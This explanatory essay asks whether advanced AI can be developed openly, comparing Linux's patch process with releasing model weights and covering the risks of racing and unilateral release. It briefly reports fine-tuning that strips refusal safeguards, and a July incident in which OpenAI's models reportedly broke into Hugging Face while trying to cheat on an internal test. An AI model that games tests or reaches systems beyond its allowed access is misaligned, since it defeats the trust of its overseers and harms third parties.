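# Can advanced AI be developed in the open, as other software has been?

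## How open software projects work, and what an AI project would have to share

Software is open source when anyone may read, use, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Much of the world's computing depends on open-source software. The best-known example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which manages a machine's processor, memory and devices. It runs on Android phones and most web servers, and thousands of people in hundreds of companies maintain it. Early researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had similar habits, publishing their methods and giving away a good deal of their code. People now disagree about whether that can continue, because some of what an advanced AI project produces could help someone do great harm.

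Software is open source because of its licence, the legal terms on which people receive it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets out ten criteria for such a licence. Recipients must be able to get the source code in the form a programmer would choose to work on, modify it and redistribute the result. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use. The stated reason is that a project gains most when the widest range of people can contribute, so the definition forbids licences from "locking anybody out of the process". Even where export law restricts a program, the licence may warn users about the law but may not include the restriction among its own terms.

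### One change on its way into Linux

In *Contribuer au noyau Linux, tu peux le faire!* (August 2026), a French hobbyist who writes as gnumdk described how he came to work on the Linux kernel. He had used Linux since 1999 but had always thought he lacked the skill to work on the kernel. Then he put a Linux system on an old phone, and the earpiece was silent in half of his calls. The fault seemed to lie in the kernel, so he downloaded the current source code, which required nobody's permission, and started looking. When Linux 7.3 came out that October, BAud's *et 1, et 2, et 3 voici Linux 7.3 !* (2026) invited readers of the same website to find gnumdk's contribution in it.

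A contributor starts from a public repository, an online store that holds the code and the history of its changes. The contributor edits a copy of the code and writes up the difference between the old text and the new as a patch. The rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* require each patch to solve one problem, and its description to cover the problem, the effect on users and any drawbacks of the fix. The contributor emails the patch to a public mailing list and to the maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the kernel, using plain text so that reviewers can quote it and comment line by line. Reviewers usually ask for changes, and the contributor replies and sends a new version. The contributor also signs the patch under a known identity, to certify the right to submit the work under an open-source licence.

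If the maintainer accepts the patch, it goes into the maintainer's own version of the kernel and then into linux-next, a public preview of the coming release, where testers can check whether it conflicts with other people's work. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks, and the maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, to merge the patches they have collected. Only he can change the official version, but he cannot read everything that goes into it. He chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one release himself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. For the rest he trusted the maintainers, who in turn trust the maintainers below them, in what developers call a chain of trust. Developers then spend six to ten weeks fixing problems, with a new test version about once a week, before the release goes out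 to everyone on the same terms.

Linux 7.3 took in 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new to the kernel, according to Vaughan-Nichols in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (2026). Few of the changes come from hobbyists. For an earlier release, Corbet, in *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026), counted 227 employers whose staff contributed. Intel's staff wrote 11% of the changes, and people with no employer wrote about 4%. For another 10%, he could not tell whether the contributor had an employer. Slightly over half of the patches carried a tag from a named reviewer. Of 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, 36% contributed to only one release. Reviewers' time is the bottleneck, and AI has made it scarcer. Vaughan-Nichols writes that the maintainer of the networking code told colleagues that a third to a half of the patches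 in his queue for 7.3 looked AI-driven and that his team was "completely overwhelmed".

Anyone can read the Linux kernel's code and propose changes to it, but a small group decides which ones to accept. Fixes for security holes that attackers could exploit go to a private address instead of the public mailing list. For severe holes, the developers may agree on a short embargo, during which they tell only the companies that deliver Linux to users, so that those companies can prepare a defence.

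In open development, outsiders can watch a project and contribute to it while it is under way, as they can with Linux. An open-source licence does not require this. A company can write a program in private, publish the code once it is finished and ignore every suggestion, and the program is still open source.

### What an AI project produces

A stranger can read the kernel's code, find the faulty line and correct it. An AI model has no such line, because programmers do not write its abilities directly. A language model starts as a huge set of arbitrary numbers. A training program has it predict what comes next in a piece of text, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Once the program has repeated this over an enormous amount of text, on thousands of specialised chips, the model can answer questions and write working programs. The resulting numbers are the model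 weights. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of chosen examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model the hospital's terminology. It can also remove safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, and that China could therefore benefit from American models with public weights even when it is short of chips.

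Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. This requires many of the original model's answers, but not its weights or code. A company that only sells access to its model is therefore still exposed to some copying.

Weights are one of several things that a project could share or keep back:

| Product | What it consists of | What it lets a holder do |
| --- | --- | --- |
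| Training data | The text, images, code and human ratings the model learned from | Trace errors and biases to their origin; train another model on the same material |
| Code | Programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it | Repeat or improve the procedure, given data and computing power |
| Research findings | Papers and know-how about which designs and settings work, and which failed | Build a comparable system sooner and with fewer dead ends |
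| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | Run the model unsupervised, study its inner workings, fine-tune it for any purpose, pass on copies |
| Safety methods | Tests for dangerous abilities, training that produces refusals, filters on what goes in and out | Protect another model; check the developer's claims; look for ways around the safeguards |
| Plans | Goals, forecasts, timetables, and who has the power to decide | Criticise the project before it acts; for a rival, decide how fast to move |

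In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code, since even a skilled reader has trouble rebuilding a system from a paper. She thought it extremely unsafe to release all the code of an AI with general, human-like abilities, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and nobody could easily stop it from spreading. She thought a developer might still publish the code that defines the system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them.

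Ten years later, her worry about code applies better to weights. Someone with the weights of a present-day language model can skip the training, which someone with only the code would have to repeat. For the largest models, only a few organisations can afford that training. CSET adds that a developer cannot close a model again after opening it. People keep their copies, and the developer cannot control how they alter them.

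The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through the developer's service, as with the models behind ChatGPT. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, or withdraw the model, but outsiders get much less chance to examine it.

### Four things that people call open

People arguing about "open AI" often treat open-source code, openly released weights, openly published science and open development as the same thing. A project can have any one of these without the others.

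Of the things an AI project would have to share, code is the least contested. PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training neural networks, and scikit-learn, a library of more traditional machine-learning methods, are both open source. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3.5 billion downloads for scikit-learn, whose core developers have received some of their funding from the French government. But a company can use these tools to train a completely closed model.

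An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Examples include Meta's Llama 2 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek also explained how it trained R1 but did not disclose the data. People often call such models open source, usually incorrectly. Llama 2's licence, for example, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's criteria.

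The Initiative has since written a separate definition for AI. As Smith and colleagues summarise it, users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer does not have to release the full training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about them, a compromise that is still in dispute. Critics argue that the weights encode patterns from the data, so the data do the job that source code does in ordinary software. Defenders point to privacy, copyright and consent, which can make full release impossible. The older definition, which requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program, does not settle the matter. The weights are the preferred form for fine-tuning a model, but they alone are a poor substitute for the data when someone wants to know why the model behaves as it does or rebuild it to remove a flaw.

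Some projects release everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published language models with their data and code, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. According to Smith and colleagues, such projects get less attention and use than the big companies' models.

Open scientific publication means researchers describe their methods and results for anyone to read. Google's researchers did this in 2017 with the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on, and DeepSeek did it with R1's training method. A laboratory can publish a great deal of its research without releasing any model weights.

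Open development is the rarest of the four among AI models. The toolkits are developed much as Linux is, and anyone can propose a change to scikit-learn. Among models, the clearest early case is BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together in a project called BigScience and released in 2022. Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2025, publishes its plans for training experiments before running them, so that outsiders can object or suggest improvements. A company that releases weights usually shares a model only once it is finished. Outsiders can then build on that model, but they have no part in how the company makes the next one.

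Each of these four can be open to a greater or lesser degree. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree, and listed source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The leading laboratories of the time published freely, but Bostrom noted that a laboratory could go further and run webcams and microphones all day so that outsiders could follow its research conversations and management meetings, or even join in. Openness about safety techniques and goals looked desirable to him, while openness about code and science might speed up a race between developers. On this account, an answer to "Should AI be open?" has to specify which products to share, how much of each, and when.

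### Who "everyone" includes

Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. A method for finding software flaws helps owners repair them and thieves exploit them. Work on how a virus spreads can guide a vaccine programme or help someone start an outbreak. Much AI research is dual-use in an especially broad way. Bostrom observed that nobody was asking for the code of autonomous weapons to be open, but that basic AI research is seldom specific to one application. It looks for general learning methods, which work on almost any task.

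Open projects like Linux share their work with everyone, and their licences let anyone use it, including people who would misuse it. For most software this has been easy to accept. The kernel makes criminals' computers run better, but it does the same for everyone else's. When kernel developers withhold something, it is the details of a single flaw, and only for a short time while they prepare a fix. AI strains this model because a project might have to withhold its main product, and for some of the harms people fear there may be no fix to wait for.

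Views on whether advanced AI can be developed in the open fall broadly into three groups. Some people think a project whose product could do great harm must stay closed, including its methods as well as its weights. Others think openness is safer even then, because secrecy leaves the technology with a few organisations that nobody else can check. A third group would close only the dangerous parts and share the rest, through measures such as staged release (making a result available in steps, with time between them to look for harm) and structured access (letting people use or study a model under enforceable conditions, without a copy of it). The groups disagree on five questions: whether the conditions that made open software work hold for AI; whether openness helps attackers or defenders more; whether withholding something delays the people it is meant to delay; whether anyone can separate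 the dangerous parts from the rest; and how secrecy harms the project itself.

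## The view that a dangerous project must stay closed

In an early internet forum debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind, one participant argued that letting anyone run the code, which few people mind with the Linux kernel, would be disastrous with AGI. Published code lets people inspect a system for errors, but it also lets them launch it. If a project publishes when its system is almost ready, its team can no longer delay the launch until the safety work is finished. Any reader can launch the system before then, whatever the others decide, and some may change its goals first. The participant would have let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place without taking a copy, but considered even that risky because news of such a system would attract spies.

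An opponent in the debate replied that developers would race whether or not they shared code, and that sharing stops any one of them from pulling far ahead. Users can also fork an open project if its owners turn bad, copying the code and carrying on without them. But a fork protects people only from a bad supplier, not from a stranger who runs a dangerous program.

A sceptic listed four conditions that would have to hold for shared code to prevent conflict, and guessed the probability of each: no system suddenly pulls far ahead of the rest (40%), nobody adds secret improvements to the shared code (20%), the competing systems balance each other at every stage (5%), and nobody gains power by making a system's goals less stable (50%). If the conditions are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.2%. The sceptic's opponent rejected most of this analysis.

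### The argument, step by step

In its strongest form, the case for closure has four premises.

1. The product could cause grave harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with expert-level knowledge of viruses, which could let people without expertise engineer a catastrophic weapon. The best objection is that a release should answer only for its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on that standard. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI was about to release the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological know-how, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), but the leading Chinese open-weight models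 did about as well.

2. Open cooperation hands the product to everyone. An open-source licence may not exclude anybody, and people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). However, having the weights is not the same as being able to use them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from them lies mostly with well-resourced actors. That barrier may not last. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that an open-weight model Meta released in October, with 816 billion weights, runs on two desktop computers.

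3. Nobody can recall a copy. Once someone has downloaded a model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the developer can no longer update that copy's safeguards or shut it down. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it may only be a reason to test a model thoroughly before release. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself asks for case-by-case analysis, and rules out release only for models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

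4. The least careful recipient therefore decides the outcome. If a million people hold a system that can design a plague, the restraint of all but one of them is not enough. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, describes an extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. This is likelier if safety is much the harder problem, if progress depends on software more than on computing power, and if organisations are bad at keeping secrets. The objection is that careful recipients have the system too and may be able to stop the careless one, which depends on whether attack or defence is easier.

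If all four premises hold, a project must keep its product to itself, along with any methods that would let outsiders rebuild it. The argument does not apply to a model that could do little harm in anyone's hands. For other models, the strength of the argument depends mostly on the first and last premises, which concern how much harm the model could do and how powerful defenders are, because the facts about copying are fairly settled.

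### Why good intentions are not enough

A careless recipient can do harm without being a criminal. Many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, thinking that a few would do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how a group takes a step too often when any member can take it alone, even if every member wants only the common good.

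Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that several groups are each able to release it. Each group has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to do so. If *N* groups make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 5%, each group is quite reliable, but the chance of a wrong release is about 23% with 5 groups, about 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100.

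In the original model, *p* comes from noisy estimates of the release's true value. Each group's estimate has a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each group has about a 16% chance of estimating it as positive, and with four groups the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Even an excellent average estimate across the groups doesn't change this, because the most optimistic group decides whether the release happens.

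The curse could affect an AI project both before and after a release. Before a release, anyone who holds the weights can publish them, so a project with many trusted members has many chances to go wrong. Afterward, everyone who has downloaded the weights can decide whether a risky use is worthwhile, and *N*, the number of people deciding, may run into the millions. But one project can do little about the curse by closing. If only one of 20 groups commits to not releasing, the chance of a wrong release falls from 64% to 62%. The curse is therefore a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for secrecy by one developer.

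These figures assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same places and run many of the same safety tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a wrong release would stay at 5% however many groups there were. The true correlation is presumably somewhere in between. Suppose half of each group's 5% comes from a mistake that all 20 share, such as a test that misses a dangerous ability, and the rest is independent. The chance of at least one wrong release is then about 42%. Correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes asking other groups a less effective remedy, since they may have missed the same thing. An optimistic bias across the whole field is a separate problem, and a working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that it could lead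 even a single group to go ahead with something very harmful.

The proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity," is that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on rules.

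Careful reasoning also helps, though less than talking does. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that a sensible group would notice that its decision matters only if every other group has held back, and would treat their restraint as evidence against release. The essay considers 15 groups whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. If each follows only its own evidence, a harmful release is about 99% certain. If each also allows for the others' restraint, a group with favourable evidence goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the essay's formulas, the risk of a harmful release then drops to about 43%, but there is an 18% chance that nobody makes a release that would have been good. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

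Some critics doubt that unilateral action is a problem at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote could include the public, and that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures.

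In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions usually cope with it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. The curse matters where society has no such later check, as with rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged to all three categories.

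### Racing

Developers also affect each other's choices. In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom argued that sharing code and science would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

A developer with a narrow lead has little time for safety work. Suppose a method for controlling an advanced system takes six months to build and test after everything else works. A team that is two years ahead can do this work and stay ahead, but a team that is one month ahead would give up its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A narrow lead also makes it harder to take precautions that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can choose it.

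Bostrom doubted that many rival AIs would keep each other in check, partly because developers who build on the same code may build the same flaw into all their systems. But he also argued in favor of openness that it may do little harm long before the dangerous stage, since the information would have spread by then anyway, and that developers who expect to share in the benefits no matter who wins have less reason to rush.

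A few years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modelled the worry about racing mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

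The result depends on what the teams know. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *μ* = 2, meaning that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
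| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity raise the risk of disaster, and so, surprisingly, does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team without this knowledge has to choose one level of safety for all situations, while teams that have it adjust their safety to the gap between them. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, which puts a number on Bostrom's point about narrow leads.

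The exception is when enmity is low and capability counts for little. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, although total ignorance is still the safest. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone knows everything and 78% if each team knows only about itself.

"Information" in the model means knowing how far along each team is, which is different from having its code or weights. Applying the model to open code also requires Bostrom's claim that sharing narrows the leader's lead and brings in more teams. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, which would lower the risk. They add that secrecy can get in the way of such trust.

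The model also assumes that the first AI is powerful enough to end the race, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that every precaution slows a team down. It includes no regulators or customers who punish carelessness. In practice, some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, which the model leaves out.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the racing argument assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a race game of at least five rounds, in which unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback. A taste for risk only partly explained the unsafe choices, because players also responded to what their opponent did and to the fear of falling behind. But the setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the game cannot show how people would act if everyone stood to lose.

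Other theorists doubt that a race is inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or accept a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to produce secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. If so, a project may be closed because of the race that closure is supposed to ease.

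### Dangerous ideas and dangerous data

Developers who close a project still have to decide what to hide. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. A general idea can also be hazardous without any details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb, for example, might have been guidance enough for a capable physicist in the 1930s. People can sometimes learn a great deal just from seeing that something is possible.

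Model weights are data in this sense. Nobody could guess them, and a project that guards its computers well may be able to keep them secret. The discovery that a certain kind of training produces a certain ability is an idea, and it can get out through a paper, a conversation or an employee who changes jobs. Competitors learn that an ability is possible even from the launch of a closed product. The strictest supporters of closure therefore want to restrict publications as well as downloads.

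Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to information that is already public helps an enemy pick it out from countless less useful facts. An obvious attempt to hide something can have the same effect. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, and it became a bestseller. Bostrom also warns that if the country leading in a military technology can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing faster may just bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. By the same reasoning, a leading AI project might have to slow down as well as keep its work secret, though how much time secrecy gains is a separate question.

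### Anthropic's position in July 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and keeps their weights private, is often seen as the leading corporate supporter of keeping AI closed. In July 2026, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models after one of them, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restricting open weights. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Anthropic did not sign.

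Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a statement milder than the case for closure. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, arguing that those who want to do harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

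Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. According to the statement, whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that danger, and the worst model might be one that China trained in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier for these dangers, because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights.

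Anthropic wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. It also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, ideally with China taking part. Amodei says that tests should establish whether open models are more dangerous, and mentions research on modular training as one way to make them safer. The statement rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, with biology as the main worry. If failing a test blocked a release, the rule could still restrict open-weight models more, because their users can remove the safeguards.

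Anthropic also has money at stake. It sells access to closed models, and Patience argues that open-weight models limit what such companies can charge even when few customers switch. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios. Amodei conceded that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but denied that this had ever been the goal. Anthropic disowned the ban, which would have protected it most directly, but action against distillation would also protect it by making cheap imitations of Claude harder to produce. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports the critics' reply that distillation is legitimate and useful, and that cutting off chip sales mainly helps China's chip industry grow.

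## The view that openness is the safer course

Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations made the opposite case in a letter published on 24 July 2026, which Anthropic did not sign. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open-weight models with the open-source software of the 1980s, whose pioneers rejected the common belief that software would improve only if companies tightly controlled the code. The letter says that most of the internet now depends on such software, and that its history shows transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The signatories think AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models that society relies on.

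The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Supporters of closed models also start from this fact, but the signatories reply that closed models are dangerous too. They give three arguments that people often treat as one.

### Three separate arguments

One argument for openness is that outsiders find faults that insiders miss. Outsiders bring other methods, and they don't share the staff's assumptions, deadlines or interest in protecting a product. In *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. People soon noticed, and the search company Perplexity fine-tuned a version of DeepSeek's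 R1 model to remove the censorship. Stanley cautions that such repairs may be incomplete. A subject that a developer left out of the original training data is probably harder to restore than one the model only learned to avoid.

Perplexity needed the weights to remove the censorship, but a few questions were enough to detect it, and anyone can question a closed model too. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards as well as censorship, so the access that lets people repair a model also lets them make it more dangerous. Outsiders can also inspect less of an open model than the comparison with source code suggests. Mozilla, one of the letter's signatories, examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Even in ordinary software, serious bugs have remained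 in public code for years.

Another argument is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. A hospital that expects criminals to use advanced AI needs a comparably good model to find the holes in its own systems and rehearse attacks. With an open-weight model, it can do this on its own machines, without describing its weak points to another company. Amodei disputes this argument in Anthropic's July statement. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The argument for openness is stronger for software, where a defender can often install a repair within days.

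The remaining argument is that closure concentrates power and creates single points of failure. When many people depend on a few closed models, one breakdown or order affects them all. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that both went down worldwide for 18 days and calls this a "kill switch". No order could have reached every copy of an open-weight model. Closed models can also do harm by themselves. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, while trying to cheat on an internal test.

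Supporters of closed development would call the kill switch an advantage, since a dangerous model ought to have one. The disagreement is about who controls the switch and whether anyone can overrule them.

The argument about power would hold even if the other two failed. If outsiders never found anything that insiders had missed, and attackers gained more from open models than defenders did, closed models would be safer in a technical sense. But a few companies, or a government that can give them orders, would still decide who may use the technology and for what. The other two arguments also depend less on public release than they seem to. A developer could let experts examine a model without giving them a copy, and could give defenders a new tool before anyone else gets it. Everyone would still depend on the developer, who could withdraw access.

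On its own, though, the argument about power shows only that keeping models closed has a serious drawback. It would not justify publishing a model that could help someone start an epidemic. It also supports having more developers, and stronger public oversight of them, about as well as it supports letting anyone download the models.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. The signatories were mostly chip and server makers, software and security companies, and investors, along with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. The model developers that signed, such as Meta and France's Mistral, already published weights.

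Three days after *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was published, 77 firms had signed it, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX had joined. Microsoft had shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

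Most of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. Forlini thinks open models could become Nvidia's main source of business over time. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, another of the first signatories, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says he coauthored the letter, announced the purchase in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want cheaper models and more control over them. Replit's president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

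OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain by financial interest. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three companies that had not signed would gain most if Washington blocked Chinese competitors, but two of them then signed. Forlini suspects that OpenAI, which had just had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly wants to discourage the government from deciding which models companies may offer. Signing also required little of OpenAI, because the letter asks the government to hold back and to pay for shared computing power and data, but does not commit any signatory to releasing weights.

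The signatories' agreement is weak evidence that openness is safer, since most of them would have reason to support openness even if it were not. Having money at stake does not make them wrong, any more than it makes Anthropic wrong. The signatories got at least part of what they wanted. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had considered a ban and decided against it, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

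### Earlier versions of the argument

People argued for developing AI in the open long before they could make money from it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early version of the case in *Open Source AI*, which he presented at a 2008 conference on AGI. He starts from the way societies rely on experts to act for everyone else. Officials and company directors may serve themselves instead, so societies usually require them to show what they are doing. Hibbard argues that the people who build a machine more intelligent than humans would be acting for all of humanity, whether they liked it or not, and would have more temptation to serve themselves than anyone before them. He therefore wanted the law to recognise their responsibility and require them to publish their designs.

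Hibbard also wanted as many intelligent people as possible to search AI designs for errors. Some researchers at the time hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to humans. Hibbard doubted that anyone could, and added that proofs often contain mistakes too, and that open publication is the best way to find them.

Hibbard anticipated the comparison of AI with nuclear and biological weapons, and accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping the details of those weapons secret. He thought the comparison failed because such weapons are good only for killing. He argued that the elites who control them have little reason to use them, since doing so would destroy wealth and undermine their legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and stronger, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good argument against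 trusting a secret AI project, but it does not cover a model that can teach someone to make a biological weapon, because such a model contains the kind of detail that Hibbard accepted was arguably better kept secret.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), developers of the open-source AGI project OpenCog, argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that locking a powerful system away does not reliably protect it, because outsiders can corrupt the leaders of the group that controls it or seize it by force, and a member can defect for money or after a quarrel. They also distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". In support of openness, they cited Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which means that bugs are easier to find and fix when many people examine the code.

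Goertzel and Pitt worried that terrorists might copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and on the internet, apparently because their members seldom have the skill to turn it into working technology. This is less reassuring now, since the main fear about advanced models is that they will supply that skill. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness an intuition and said that neither open nor closed development was a panacea.

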